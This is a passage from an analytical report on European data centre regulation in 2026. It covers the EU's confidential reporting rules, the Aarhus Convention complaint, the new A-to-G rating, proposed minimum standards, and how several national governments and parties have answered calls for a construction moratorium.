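| Pause, learn which it is, refuse a bad one | +€85 million | 0 | +€42.5 million |
| Pause, learn nothing, approve | +€85 million | –€68 million | +€8.5 million |
| Approve now with conditions that prevent most of the harm | +€95 million | –€20 million | +€37.5 million |

Here pausing first is slightly better than setting conditions. If a third of developers left for another country during the pause, its average value would fall to about €28 million, and setting conditions would be better. A pause in which nobody learns anything is worse than simply approving the project. The case for pausing first therefore depends heavily on what authorities and residents could find out in the meantime.

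### What operators report and who can see it

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, as revised in 2023, requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of IT load to report a set of figures to the authorities every year. Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026) lists many of these figures, which cover most of what a neighbour would want to know: total energy use, the amount and type of renewable energy, the heat reused and its temperature, the refrigerants, and water intake, with drinking water counted separately.

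The directive also requires operators to publish their main figures, but it exempts business secrets. Few operators publish much, even in the Netherlands, which is one of the more open countries. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom there, found 186 large data centres operating in the country in late 2025. Only 44 had published their electricity use and 47 their water use, according to The News International's *Are Europe's data centres hiding their water use?* (2026).

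The authorities lack many of the facts too. Schmidt and Joyner report that only 36% of eligible data centres, around 770, had sent in their figures by April 2026, and that the Commission considered 80% of that data reliable. The Commission therefore has usable figures for less than 30% of the eligible sites.

The Commission publishes only totals, but the gaps in reporting are obvious even from these. *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres' energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the 2025 totals as 20.7 TWh of electricity and more than 8 million cubic metres of water. Irish data centres alone used 7.7 TWh that year, which is more than a third of the reported total, but their actual share of EU data centre electricity use is certainly not that large. The Commission's own impact assessment for CADA estimated water use at 76 million cubic metres, about nine times the reported amount.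 Reported electricity use grew by 26% and reported water use by 52%, but some of that growth may only be because more operators filled in the form.

### The confidentiality clause

The Commission also had to write detailed instructions for the reporting duty. Under its first draft, in December 2023, the data would be published "in aggregated form". Early in 2024 Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, each proposed adding the same article, which classed all information on individual sites as confidential. Schmidt and Joyner found that the final text of March 2024 contained this article almost word for word. The article requires the Commission and national governments to keep confidential "all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres".

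The Commission told the journalists that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. It had indeed planned to publish only totals, but a resident could still have requested the figures for one site under freedom of information law. The new article also blocked these requests.

Early in 2025 a senior Commission official emailed national authorities to stress that they were obliged to keep the figures confidential. The article already required this, but the email discouraged any official who might have considered a request on its merits.

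After the revelations, the Commission rejected "the accusation of ad verbatim copy-pasting of industry lobbying", according to AFP's report in The Star, *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026). This denial does not strictly contradict a finding of "almost word for word" copying. An official also told Schmidt and Joyner that the Commission had received many comments and adopted a text that reflected them.

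The secrecy clause does protect operators, because a competitor could estimate how full a site is from its electricity use. Sources close to the Commission also said that operators might stop reporting if their figures became public. That argument is weak, because nearly two thirds of operators failed to report even when promised secrecy. Almost a quarter of large Dutch sites already publish their electricity use, so doing so is unlikely to ruin an operator.

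Joyner and Schmidt (2026), in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*, report that 35 members of the European Parliament called the clause unlawful in May and asked the Commission to drop it. In their letter, they argued that the Commission's draft rules for a new data centre label still contained Microsoft's wording, Euronews reported. Article 5(5) of the version the Commission adopted in September also keeps site data confidential.

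Secrecy is a better argument for disclosure than for a moratorium, because the Commission could delete the confidentiality clause without halting any construction. Campaigners can answer that the Commission has had the chance to delete it and declined, and that companies would have more reason to accept disclosure if they could not build without it.

### The challenge under the Aarhus Convention

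The Aarhus Convention gives people a right to environmental information, a right to take part in environmental decisions, and access to the courts to enforce both. The EU joined it in 2005. The convention lets authorities withhold commercial secrets, but they must read that exception narrowly and weigh it against the public interest. They may not use it to withhold emissions information that matters for protecting the environment.

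Lighthouse Reports tested these rights by requesting the full set of figures in all 27 member states and a sample from the Commission. After a year of such attempts, it filed a complaint with the convention's Compliance Committee at the end of September 2026. In *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026), it accuses the Commission of breaching all three rights, arguing that people who don't know a site's impact can't usefully take part in decisions about it.

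Some lawyers support the complaint. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could break EU transparency rules. One of them, Jerzy Jendrośka, spent 19 years on the body that oversees the convention and could not recall a comparable case. Transparency International EU's *Where transparency protects the climate* cites the clause as one of several signs that the Commission is reluctant to comply with the convention.

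Kristina Irion, another of the scholars, probably identified the clause's weakest point when she said that authorities should decide case by case what deserves protection. The Commission could argue that a site's electricity use is not information on emissions because the CO2 comes from a power station elsewhere, and that argument might succeed in some cases. But Article 5 rules out any case-by-case weighing, even for waste heat, which EU law on industrial pollution treats as an emission.

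The committee was due to decide whether to admit the complaint at its session in Geneva from 9 to 13 November (United Nations, *Compliance Committee under the Aarhus Convention*, 2026). The press does not seem to have reported a decision by early December. If the committee admits the complaint, it will still have to examine the substance, which can take years, and it can only make findings and recommendations. A court could annul the clause or refuse to apply it, so a lawsuit over a refused request might get the figures released sooner.

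### The A to G rating

The label, the first of the EU's new conditions, will grade each data centre from A to G on energy efficiency, water use and clean power. The rules also cover waste heat, clean electricity generated on site, and flexibility, which means using less power when the grid is under strain.

The Commission's package on data centre efficiency arrived late. The Commission had planned it for the first quarter of 2026, according to White & Case's *Data centres and energy consumption*. In June, *EU tells Big Tech* (Stan, 2026) reported that a dispute over nuclear power was holding up the label. Grading sites on clean power requires deciding whether nuclear electricity deserves the same credit as wind. The decision affects where companies build, since a site in France gets most of its power from reactors. The Energy Commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, said at the time that AI companies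 were welcome if they supported renewable and nuclear power and recycled their heat.

The Commission adopted the scheme on 21 September. One of its aims is to increase the use of "renewables and low carbon energy" (European Commission, *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres*, 2026). EU texts normally count nuclear power as low-carbon, so its supporters seem to have got at least part of what they wanted.

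Sites with at least 500 kW of IT load must take part, and some others may volunteer. According to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026), the first labels are expected in 2027 and a review by the end of 2028. Parliament and the Council had two months to object. They could only accept or reject the scheme, so members could block the confidentiality clause only by voting down the whole label. WeMove Europe urged them to object by 9 November, but there was no sign by early December that Parliament had done so.

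Lighthouse's main criticism is that the grades measure ratios. At 70% average use, a 100 MW site with a PUE of 1.2 consumes 736 gigawatt-hours a year, while a 1 MW site with a PUE of 1.4 consumes under 9. The large site would score better on energy because it is more efficient, although it puts about 85 times as much load on the grid. A resident could calculate a site's maximum consumption from its PUE and announced capacity, but not its actual consumption.

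*EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (Mereu, 2026) criticises the treatment of renewable power certificates, which could improve a site's grade without changing its power supply.

The industry lobby group CCIA had its own objections, which it published the same day in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026). A data centre in Seville does need more cooling than one in northern Sweden, however good its engineers are. The Commission partly answers this by presenting the label as a way to compare sites in the same region. A low grade for a hot, dry location would also help anyone deciding where to build.

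The label does not require data centres to improve, and one rated G can keep running. The label could still have financial consequences. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* predicts that public buyers will use it when they award contracts, and that officials will use it in sustainability assessments under CADA.

### Minimum standards and the voluntary agreement

Minimum performance standards would go further, because a site that missed them would be breaking the law. They are still only an idea. A consultation open from 21 September to 14 December 2026 covers whether they should follow the label (Nordqvist, 2026, *EU publishes data-centre rating rules and opens consultation on minimum standards*). Greens/EFA's *Tell Europe* (2026) offers citizens suggested answers. The Commission plans a legislative proposal for the second quarter of 2027. The supporting study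 runs for 24 months from early 2026, so it may finish after the proposal appears.

EU laws usually take a year and a half to two years to negotiate, and operators then get time to comply, so the standards are unlikely to bind anyone before 2029. If they applied from the end of 2029, and capacity grew by the 12% a year that the Commission expects without new laws, developers would have added about 5.6 GW since the end of 2026.

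Meanwhile, the Commission is preparing a softer measure, a voluntary agreement to speed up the expansion. Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026) reported on a leaked draft on 26 November. This is probably the "tripartite agreement" that lawyers described in June. Operators that sign one would make their power use more flexible, design their sites to reuse waste heat, and coordinate their plans with national energy planning. Jones Day's *EU Data Center Rules Combine Expansion Incentives with New Energy Obligations* (2026) says that early signatories may get better access to the grid. The industry association EUDCA (2026) prepared for this on 3 June, the day the Commission published CADA, by co-signing a declaration of intent on cooperation with energy companies and local authorities.

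| Measure | What it requires | Of whom | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | yearly figures on energy, water and heat, kept confidential for each site | sites of at least 500 kW | in force |
| Rating | a public grade from A to G | the same sites, plus volunteers | 2027 |
| Minimum standards | a level of performance still to be decided | still to be decided | proposal in spring 2027, binding probably not before 2029 |
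| Voluntary agreement | flexible power use, heat reuse, joint planning | companies that sign | once they sign |

A voluntary agreement can work if signing brings a real advantage. In Frankfurt or Dublin, where a grid connection takes seven to ten years, a better place in the queue would give companies good reason to accept flexible power use, which would also help other customers. But ECOS's *Data centres report* (2025), from an environmental group that works on technical standards, argued that the EU's 2030 climate and renewable energy goals are in jeopardy without "ambitious and enforceable" targets. To be enforceable, a voluntary agreement would have to withdraw the benefit from operators that break their promise. The authorities would also have to check compliance, and they have not yet managed to make most operators fill in a compulsory form.

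### How the two routes compare

At the same level of government, a pause is only a little faster than conditions for anything a permit can cover. The Dutch town of Haarlemmermeer stopped new data centres with a single council decision, but it could have acted just as quickly on a single project by requiring dry cooling or quieter fans in the permit. The EU will need years to agree on minimum standards, so comparing those with the town's pause exaggerates the difference in speed. The difference is larger for questions that no single permit can settle, such as how much of the region's electricity should go to data centres.

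Legal certainty depends more on the drafting than on the choice between a pause and conditions. Developers can plan around a pause with a clear threshold and an end date, and courts are likely to accept it if it serves a genuine purpose. The coalition's pause would leave developers uncertain, because nobody knows what would count as a democratic decision. A numerical standard for water or efficiency is clearer than either kind of pause. A general test of public benefit is not clearer, and it could conflict with the EU's Services Directive if developers had to prove that the economy needs their project.

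Conditions can do more than a pause about projects that already have approval, which most of the earlier pauses spared. The reporting duty and the label apply to existing sites, and legislators could write minimum standards that also apply to them after a transition period. A standard might therefore help someone who lives next to a data centre that opened in 2020 and uses a lot of water, whereas a pause would not. Halting half-built sites, as the coalition's wording implies, would have a more immediate effect than any standard, but the government would probably have to pay compensation.

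The best argument for a pause is that it gives governments bargaining power. If construction continues while officials write the rules, developers benefit from delay because they can finish more buildings under the old rules. During a pause, delay costs them money, so they have a reason to supply data and accept terms. When Singapore ended its pause, it set strict conditions and still had far more applicants than it had capacity for. Not every government could repeat that, since a small town with only one interested company may lose it. Around Amsterdam and Dublin, authorities already have much of this power without a moratorium because grid capacity is scarce.

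A pause can also drag on. The halt around Dublin lasted four years, and Amsterdam needed a second freeze because the first had not produced binding rules. A pause that ends automatically unless elected politicians vote to renew it would reduce that risk. Conditions can arrive after the data centres are built, or be weakened before they take effect. ITdaily's *EU weakens climate rules for data centers* describes a draft, seen by the Financial Times, that would make it cheaper for operators to offset their emissions by investing in green projects elsewhere.

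Conditions on individual sites also don't limit total electricity use. The 5.6 GW that could open before any standards apply would use about 45 TWh a year, assuming an average load of 70% and a PUE of 1.3. Lowering the PUE to 1.2 would save only about 3.4 TWh. If the objection is to the amount of electricity, a government needs a cap on capacity, as Amsterdam has, or a rule that each new site supply its own clean power. A temporary pause wouldn't limit the total for long either, unless a cap followed.

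### Fast approval for good projects, refusal for poor ones

Some opponents of a moratorium would instead set conditions for approval. On the Australian panel with Cumbo, Noroozinejad proposed fast approval for projects that bring clean energy, use water responsibly, report openly, create local jobs and pay a fair share of grid costs. Officials would reject the rest. Olivia Shen of the University of Sydney added that companies currently pay a premium for good locations, and that governments can use this money to get more renewable power and batteries built, whereas a pause would send it abroad.

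Setting conditions is the strongest alternative to a moratorium because projects differ so much. A dry-cooled data centre on the site of an old coal power station, with new wind power and a heat network nearby, has little in common with a gas-fired one in a drought-prone valley. Delaying the first for two years to stop the second is wasteful if officials can tell them apart.

They can do so only if they have reliable figures and are free to refuse. Michael Vardon, who supported a pause on the same panel, wanted a brief one on new approvals, limited to the river basins and grids under the most strain, while statisticians collected the figures. He would let the statisticians keep each operator's data confidential. European authorities already have the power to collect such data, so his kind of pause could be short, but residents would know no more than they do now. A European version could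 end when operators in the area had reported and the authorities had published the figures for each site. Companies would then control much of the timetable, and ending the pause would not require agreement about what AI is for.

CADA sets out in detail how developers would get faster permits, but the EU has no comparable rules on which projects to refuse. The nearest thing, a set of minimum standards, is still out for consultation. National and local authorities can fill that gap sooner. One modest step would be to refuse new permits or grid connections to any operator that has not reported on the data centres it already runs.

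## What national governments have done

No national, regional or city government in Europe appears to have adopted a moratorium between the November call and early December 2026. This is more certain for countries than for towns, because a national halt would have been reported across the continent, while a small council could pause permits without anyone outside the area noticing.

Menconi (2026), in *San Jose enacts temporary data center moratorium*, reports that the Californian city's council imposed a temporary ban on data centre projects in mid-November while it writes new standards for the industry. The council acted under growing public pressure, but there is no sign that the European protests influenced its decision.

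Opposition in Europe continued after the protests. At the end of November, Euronews' *Europe’s data centre boom faces growing backlash from locals* (2026) described residents from Ireland to Finland objecting to new projects. Governments that restrict data centres mostly use measures weaker than a moratorium, giving data centres lower priority in the grid connection queue or attaching conditions to new sites.

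| Country | Building plans | Restriction | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Growth Zones, at least 6 GW of AI capacity by 2030 | none aimed at data centres as a class | none |
| France | €109 billion of private investment announced in 2025 | none aimed at data centres as a class | none |
| Germany | from about 2 GW to more than 4 GW by 2030 | efficiency and waste heat rules, which the government wants to relax | condition |
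| Ireland | new connections possible again since December 2025 | developers must bring their own power | condition |
| Spain | bid for an AI gigafactory, fast approval in Aragon | royal decree tightening oversight | condition |
| Denmark | mainly private projects | data centres go to the back of the connection queue | lower place in the queue |
| Netherlands | AI factory in Groningen | hyperscale sites in two places only, priority for housing, freeze in Amsterdam | siting limit, lower place in the queue, local moratorium |
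| Finland | mainly private projects | criminal inquiry at one Google site | none |

### Britain's growth zones

In January 2025 the British government announced AI Growth Zones, areas where it helps data centre developers get planning permission and electricity. It chose Culham in Oxfordshire as the first zone, and others followed in north-east England, Wales and Scotland.

In November 2025 the government also promised data centres in some zones cheaper electricity from April 2027, with a discount of up to £24 per MWh in Scotland. At that rate, the 100 MW example site would save about £19 million a year, or £56,000 for each of its roughly 340 permanent jobs. A reasonable argument for the discount is that Scotland often has more wind power than the lines to England can carry, and the grid operator then pays wind farms to switch off. A data centre in Scotland can use some of that power, while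 one near London adds to the strain on the grid.

The UK government has also made planning easier. Since early 2026, developers of large data centres in England have been able to ask for their projects to count as nationally significant, in which case a minister decides instead of the local council. Ministers could already overrule a council on appeal. The Ecologist's *Hyperscale data centre protests* reports that the government admitted a "serious logical error" after it had let a big Buckinghamshire project go ahead on appeal with too few environmental safeguards.

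Global Action Plan, the charity that coordinates the European coalition, and Foxglove had challenged that approval in court. This is one of the few cases in which campaigners clearly made a government back down, but the concession covered only that approval, and ministers did not change their policy on other sites.

The government has not granted the pause that Global Action Plan demands in its petition to the energy and science ministers. The charity also asks councillors to pledge to oppose data centres in their area. English law allows councillors to state a view in advance, but they must still consider each application with an open mind. If a council refused a project with the votes of members who had promised to refuse every data centre, the developer would have grounds to challenge the decision.

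Water is an obvious place for Britain to start if it wants to set conditions on new data centres rather than pause them. According to Global Action Plan, 84% of the proposed data centres are in areas that will soon face significant water scarcity, yet the government does not require operators to disclose how much water they use. Thames Water, a utility, estimates that one data centre can need up to 19 million litres a day, according to The Ecologist. Evaporating a litre of water removes two thirds of a kWh of heat, so that much water could cool more than 500 MW of computers. The estimate must therefore describe a very large site on a hot day. Without disclosure, residents cannot tell whether a project near them would use anywhere near that much.

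Setting a condition for new data centres might also be more popular than pausing construction. In a 2025 British poll by Savanta for Beyond Fossil Fuels, more than three quarters of respondents said data centres should be built only if new renewable energy powers them. A moratorium would satisfy these respondents only if it ended with such a rule.

### France's campuses

France has done the most to attract very large data centres. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment, including money from the United Arab Emirates for a campus of up to 1 GW. Three months later, the Emirati fund MGX, the French public investment bank Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia presented plans for a 1.4 GW campus in Fouju, near Paris.

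The €109 billion consists of investors' announcements, so, like the British queue, it is a poor guide to what will open. The French state contributes mainly land, permits and power. In early 2025 it identified 35 sites suitable for data centres, and the grid operator offers faster connections at some of the largest. Denmark, by contrast, has moved data centres to the back of its queue for grid connections.

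France can be this generous because it has electricity to spare. It exported a net 89 TWh in 2024, most of it from nuclear plants. If the Fouju campus's maximum draw is 1.4 GW and it averages 70% of that, it will use about 8.6 TWh a year, or a tenth of those exports. At 30 g of CO2 per kWh, its emissions would be about 260,000 tonnes a year.

That way of counting emissions is favourable, because electricity that France uses at home can't go to Germany or Italy, where a gas plant may have to replace it. If gas replaced all of it, emissions would rise by about 3.4 million tonnes, 13 times as much. As long as the EU's carbon cap holds, other companies would have to cut their emissions to compensate. Even so, a French campus is probably better for the climate than the same campus in most other countries, partly because France can keep reactors running at night that would otherwise reduce output.

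Grid shortages led other governments to restrict data centres, but they are much less of a reason to do so in France. A French moratorium would have to be based on concerns about land, water or local consent, or on objections to AI itself.

### Germany's targets

The German government's recent data centre strategy aims to increase the country's IT load from about 2 GW to more than 4 GW by 2030 and to quadruple its AI capacity. Burtscher (2026) cites these targets and criticises the accompanying policy in *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt*, a guest article on netzpolitik.org. Doubling the IT load in four years requires growth of 19% a year, close to the 17% needed to meet the Commission's goal of tripling EU capacity in seven years.

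In October the German government also agreed to work more closely with Nvidia on AI. Chancellor Friedrich Merz and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented the agreement at an investment summit in Berlin as a way to strengthen competitiveness.

Researchers at the Borderstep institute and elsewhere forecast for the economy ministry that German data centres will use about 80 TWh a year by 2045. That is four times current use, which implies about 20 TWh now. This is surprisingly high for 2 GW of computers, which would use only 23 TWh if they ran at full power all year at a PUE of 1.3. The 20 TWh probably includes many small server rooms that the 2 GW leaves out. Combining the two figures to conclude that German data centres are almost full would be a mistake, as would relying on Schulze's 35%.

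### The rules Germany wants to relax

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 sets stricter conditions than EU law. A data centre that opens from July 2026 must have a PUE of 1.2 or lower. It must also reuse part of its energy as heat, and the required share rises in steps to 20% for sites that open from July 2028.

Germany's heat rule initially requires new data centres to reuse 10% of their energy. The government told parliament in October that it could not yet say how much CO2 this would save, because the rule covers only sites that began operating on or after 1 July, according to the Bundestag's *Nutzung von Abwärme aus Rechenzentren* (2026). If the 100 MW example site reused 10% of its electricity as heat, it could warm about 8,000 homes.

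The cabinet agreed to loosen the act on 24 June, a week before those rules took effect for new sites. Tageblatt's *Regierung lockert Effizienzregeln für Rechenzentren* (2026) reported that data centres would get more time to meet efficiency requirements and switch to renewable energy. The government promised relief for business, while the opposition called the bill a step backwards.

The German federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026), would generally cut national rules back to the minimum that the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires. The government expects this to save businesses around €760 million a year, plus a one-time €2.9 billion. These savings cover all kinds of companies, and the bill's summary gives no separate figure for data centres. Public authorities would have to spend about €20 million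 more each year.

The government treats the bill as urgent because Germany missed the directive's October 2025 deadline and could face financial penalties. This is a good reason to pass the missing provisions quickly, but not to relax the ones that go further, since the directive lets countries exceed its minimum requirements.

The bill would also exempt some smaller sites. The 2023 act covers data centres with a connection of at least 300 kW, while the bill would cover only those with at least 500 kW of IT load, the threshold the EU uses for reporting. This matters little for the coalition's demand, which concerns large sites.

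Under one new duty, a company would have to assess different ways of saving energy, including flexible demand, before making a planning or investment decision worth more than €100 million. If the project needed a permit, the authorities would have to check that the company had made the assessment, but apparently not that it had chosen the most efficient option. A developer could therefore comply even if it assessed a more efficient cooling system and rejected it.

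### How much the German dispute is worth

Germany publishes more about individual data centres than most EU countries. Since August 2026 it has had a public register, which gives figures for 319 named sites and lists another 166 anonymously. Burtscher compares this with Borderstep's estimate of 2,000 sites, treating all of them as required to report, which would put the response rate at 24%. The true rate must be higher, because the estimate includes every site with a connection above 100 kW and many of those fall below the act's threshold. It is impossible to say how much higher.

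Germany's environment agency found from the register that just over a third of data centres already meet future PUE requirements. A third of the sites listed individually have a PUE above 1.5. Existing sites reuse only about 3% of their energy as heat. Operators with good figures have more reason to report them, so data centres missing from the register may be less efficient.

These findings weaken the claim that strict limits are unachievable, at least for PUE. They also suggest that operators will reuse little heat unless the law requires it. A new site can plan for heat reuse from the start, whereas an old one may be far from a heat network.

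As at EU level, a stricter PUE limit would do little to reduce total consumption. If Germany adds 2 GW of IT load and uses 70% of it on average, the new sites will need about 14.7 TWh a year at a PUE of 1.2, or 15.9 TWh at 1.3. The stricter limit would save 1.2 TWh a year, enough to supply several hundred thousand homes, but meeting the government's expansion target would add more than ten times that much demand to the grid.

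Oder (2026) reported in *Anhörung zum Energieeffizienzgesetz* that environmental groups and the industry disagreed sharply over the bill before a committee hearing in October. Neither side was satisfied with it. In September, the digital industry association Bitkom (2026) had asked for more practical requirements and rules in line with the rest of Europe. In July, the Bundesrat (2026), which represents Germany's states, had welcomed both the planned efficiency requirements and the expansion of data centres as a contribution to digital and economic sovereignty.

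AlgorithmWatch collected more than 160,000 signatures against the reform over the summer. It then ran an email campaign with the Munich Environmental Institute, and Turki reported that more than 20,000 people had written to members of the energy committee by early November. Those people were asking parliament to keep existing conditions, which is not evidence that they support a moratorium, though some may.

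The German government sent the bill to reform the Energy Efficiency Act to parliament in September, according to the Bundestag's *Bundesregierung legt Reform des Energieeffizienzgesetzes vor* (2026), and the vote was due in November. The outcome of the vote is unclear. The 2023 act applies until a new law takes effect. Neither version would stop a developer that met the conditions from building a data centre.

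### Ireland after the Dublin stop

Ireland replaced its halt on new connections around Dublin with conditions in December 2025. A large new data centre must have generators or batteries, on site or nearby, that can match the power it requests from the grid. It must also cover 80% of its yearly consumption with renewable energy, though developers have several years to reach that share. The example site would need about 130 MW of generators or batteries, plus roughly 240 MW of new wind farms to reach the 80%, if the wind farms ran at 30% of their maximum output on average.

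The first condition addresses the risk of blackouts, which was the reason for the halt. But gas generators can satisfy it, and campaigners object to gas almost as much as to the data centres. Rosi Leonard of Friends of the Earth Ireland told Jahangir that people are also worried about the government's proposed terminal in the west of the country. It would import liquefied gas from the United States, some of it from fracking, which Ireland bans. The government argues for a terminal mainly to secure supply in an emergency, so data centres are not the only reason for it, but they make the country's demand for gas harder to reduce.

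South Dublin County Council, whose area contains many of Ireland's data centres, voted in 2022 to exclude new ones from its development plan, but the national government ordered it to reverse the decision. An Irish town that tried to adopt the coalition's moratorium could expect the same, because ministers can direct councils to follow national policy.

Public pressure on the government has grown since then. In a September editorial, The Irish Times (2026) described a rift between voters and the government and called for more rigorous scrutiny of current policy. Politico reported in 2026 that the government planned to respond to the backlash, but the plans have not led to a new halt.

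Protesters in Dublin called for a moratorium on new large-scale projects in November. The crowd apparently numbered in the thousands, according to Wade (2026) in *Ireland is Helping Shape a Data Center Boom That Could Benefit*. She supports the campaign, and her article is an opinion piece, but even 2,000 people would be several times the number that occupied the Amsterdam building site.

Days later, Dublin hosted two meetings of European leaders with AI sovereignty high on the agenda. Wade argues that Ireland is using its Council presidency to steer CADA towards the American companies on which Europe already depends too much. A presidency has influence because it drafts the compromises that other governments discuss, but it cannot adopt them alone. Several of the countries that want more data centres also have no comparable American presence. The meetings do show the Irish government's priorities.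 It received the protesters' demand and hosted EU leaders in the same week, and it kept working on a law to speed up construction.

### Spain's decree and Aragon's welcome

Spain's national government has tightened oversight of data centres by royal decree, a regulation that the cabinet can adopt without a vote in parliament. The draft it published for comment in 2025 applied to sites of 500 kW or more and covered waste heat and reporting on energy and water. Operators that meet these conditions can build as much as before.

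The same government wants more computing capacity, and in 2025 it backed a bid for an AI gigafactory at Móra la Nova in Catalonia, with investment of about €5 billion. An operator there would also have to follow the decree, so the government can say that the two policies are compatible. This will not satisfy campaigners who want less computing rather than better documentation of it.

Spain's regions control land-use planning, and Aragon has used that power to attract data centres. It has declared Amazon's projects and several others of general interest to the region, which shortens the procedures and lets the regional government override municipal plans. Amazon announced in 2024 that it would invest €15.7 billion in Aragon over ten years.

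The division of powers makes a Spanish moratorium difficult. The national government would struggle to stop building permits in Aragon, but it regulates access to the electricity network, so it could more easily halt new connections. Aragon could stop the permits but has chosen to speed them up. A village council can object to a project, but it cannot block one that the region has declared to be of general interest.

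The activists therefore had good reason to march in Zaragoza, the regional capital. The decree addresses some of their complaints about missing figures but not their main demand. It began as a measure to write EU reporting rules into national law, well before the coalition existed.

### Denmark's queue

Denmark's emergency measures come closest to a national restriction on all data centre projects. They put data centres at the back of the queue for grid connections. A data centre can still get power if enough is left over, so the measures are not formally a moratorium.

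The capacity left for data centres depends on how much other users request. For example, if a region can connect 500 MW over the next few years and homes, factories and heat pumps request 350 MW, data centres at the back of the queue get the remaining 150 MW, even if they have requested 800 MW. If the other requests rise to 500 MW, data centres get nothing, and the measure works like a moratorium without an end date. If the network company then builds another substation, some data centres can connect again without a new political decision.

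This approach directly addresses the complaint that data centres take power from homes. It also removes the advantage that the old first-come, first-served rule gave to developers who applied early for sites that may never open. Its effect on climate emissions is less certain, because a developer at the back of the queue can move to another country or, if the authorities allow it, install gas turbines.

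Denmark needs a sound legal basis for the rule because EU law requires network companies not to discriminate between customers. It can argue that a single data centre may need as much power as a city and can be built elsewhere more easily than a hospital. The argument is weaker if the rule also covers small data centres that use no more power than a bakery.

The measures respond to pressure on the grid and do not depend on opinions about AI, so the reason for them would disappear if the grid shortage ended. A Danish campaigner may welcome the result, but the coalition cannot claim it as acceptance of its argument.

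### The Dutch combination

The Netherlands uses more kinds of restriction than any other country covered here. National planning rules allow new hyperscale data centres only in Hollands Kroon in North Holland and Het Hogeland in Groningen, where Microsoft and Google already have large campuses. These rules are permanent, so they are a siting limit rather than a moratorium.

The Dutch rules give priority to housing and other essential uses, which puts commercial data centres lower in the queue, as in Denmark. Unlike the Danish rules, they don't single out data centres to go last, so a data centre still competes on equal terms with an office block or a warehouse. This is easier to defend against a claim of discrimination, but it protects residents less if other commercial customers also need a lot of power.

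Amsterdam has the clearest local moratorium in force in 2026. In 2025, the city ruled out new data centres until at least 2030, except for projects that already had approval or contracts, such as the Microsoft campus. It cited shortages of electricity and space. By the time of the November occupation, the city had already adopted much of what the coalition wants for future projects.

The Dutch national government still wants some computing capacity of its own and is helping to pay for an AI factory in the city of Groningen. The total budget is about €200 million, a fifth of the cost of the Amsterdam campus. The EU pays about a third, and the region contributes from a fund set up after decades of earthquakes caused by gas extraction. A country can evidently limit commercial hyperscale sites while building a smaller public one. A government adopting the coalition's demand would have to consider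 this kind of exemption.

### Finland's inquiry and its tax change

Finnish authorities have opened a criminal inquiry into suspected environmental damage at a Google site. The inquiry can lead to a prosecution, but it does not restrict other data centre developers. WeMove Europe accuses Google of felling 250,000 trees in Finland. Even if Google did so, it may not have committed a crime, since a landowner with the right permits may clear a forest.

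The case is relevant to whether governments should pause construction or allow it under conditions. Environmental law can punish a company only after it has damaged a site, though the threat of punishment may deter other companies. A moratorium would have prevented the damage, but it would also have stopped construction at sites where nobody suspects a problem.

Finland attracts data centres with a cold climate, clean electricity and low prices. Google's older campus at Hamina uses seawater for cooling and supplies heat to the town. Until recently the state also taxed data centres' electricity at 0.05 cents per kWh instead of the ordinary 2.24 cents. In September 2025 the government announced that it would end the discount from July 2026.

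For the example site, the difference is about €17 million a year. Britain plans to give data centres in Scotland a discount of nearly the same size. The Finnish change does not ban any site or set a limit, so it is not a restriction in the sense used here. It may still discourage more projects than an efficiency rule would, because it adds almost a quarter to an electricity price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The Finnish government made the change to raise budget revenue, more than a year before the protests.

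### Replies to the coalition

No European minister appears to have credited Stop Dirty Data Centres when announcing a restriction. The coalition is unlikely to have prompted most of the measures, because Ireland's connection rules, Amsterdam's freeze, the Dutch priority list and Finland's tax change all came before it went public in October 2026. Residents and environmental groups had been complaining for years and may have influenced some of these decisions, but overloaded grids and tight budgets are enough to explain most of them.

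Officials have mostly answered narrower questions than whether a general moratorium would be right. The Dutch housing minister replied to members of parliament about the Amsterdam campus seven months before activists occupied it. The European Commission defended its confidentiality clause to journalists, and the British government conceded a point in court. None of them had to answer the broader question, and a government that wants to avoid it can keep dealing with one site or one rule at a time.

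The Ecologist reported in February that the UN Special Rapporteur on water had called for a moratorium on data centre expansion because of the water needed for cooling. The UN Human Rights Council appoints special rapporteurs as independent experts, so the call does not bind governments or commit the UN. It also predates the European coalition. Campaigners can still cite it as official support for a pause when a minister tells them that nobody in a position of responsibility supports one.

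## Which parties and parliaments took up the demand

The Scottish Parliament has probably come closest of Europe's parliaments to what the coalition wants. On 16 September 2026 it backed a pause in planning decisions on hyperscale data centres until the Scottish Government had published national guidance. Stop Dirty Data Centres went public only on 2 October, and most of the party support for a pause predates the November protests. In Ireland, the left-wing People Before Profit put a bill against new data centres to parliament in 2021.

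Positions range from a moratorium to faster building, with binding limits and voluntary commitments in between.

| Party | Position | Evidence | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish Greens | moratorium | motions in parliament | June to September |
| Scottish National Party (SNP) | moratorium as a party, less clear in government | National Council decision, vote | July, September |
| Green Party of England and Wales | moratorium, except for local-scale sites | leader's statement | August |
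| Scottish Labour | pause until guidance exists | its own amendment | September |
| Scottish Liberal Democrats | pause until guidance exists | vote | September |
| Greens/EFA in the European Parliament | binding limits | webinar, consultation drive | November and December |
| Spanish Socialists | binding limits and more data centres | government decree | August to November |
| German Greens and Left | binding limits | accepted a petition | by November |
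| German Social Democrats (SPD) | mixed | accepted the petition, share responsibility for the bill it opposed | by November |
| German Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) | expansion under lighter rules | declined the petition | by November |
| Spanish People's Party (PP) | faster building | Zaragoza vote, promise to repeal the decree | November |
| British Labour government | faster building | refusal of a pause | August |

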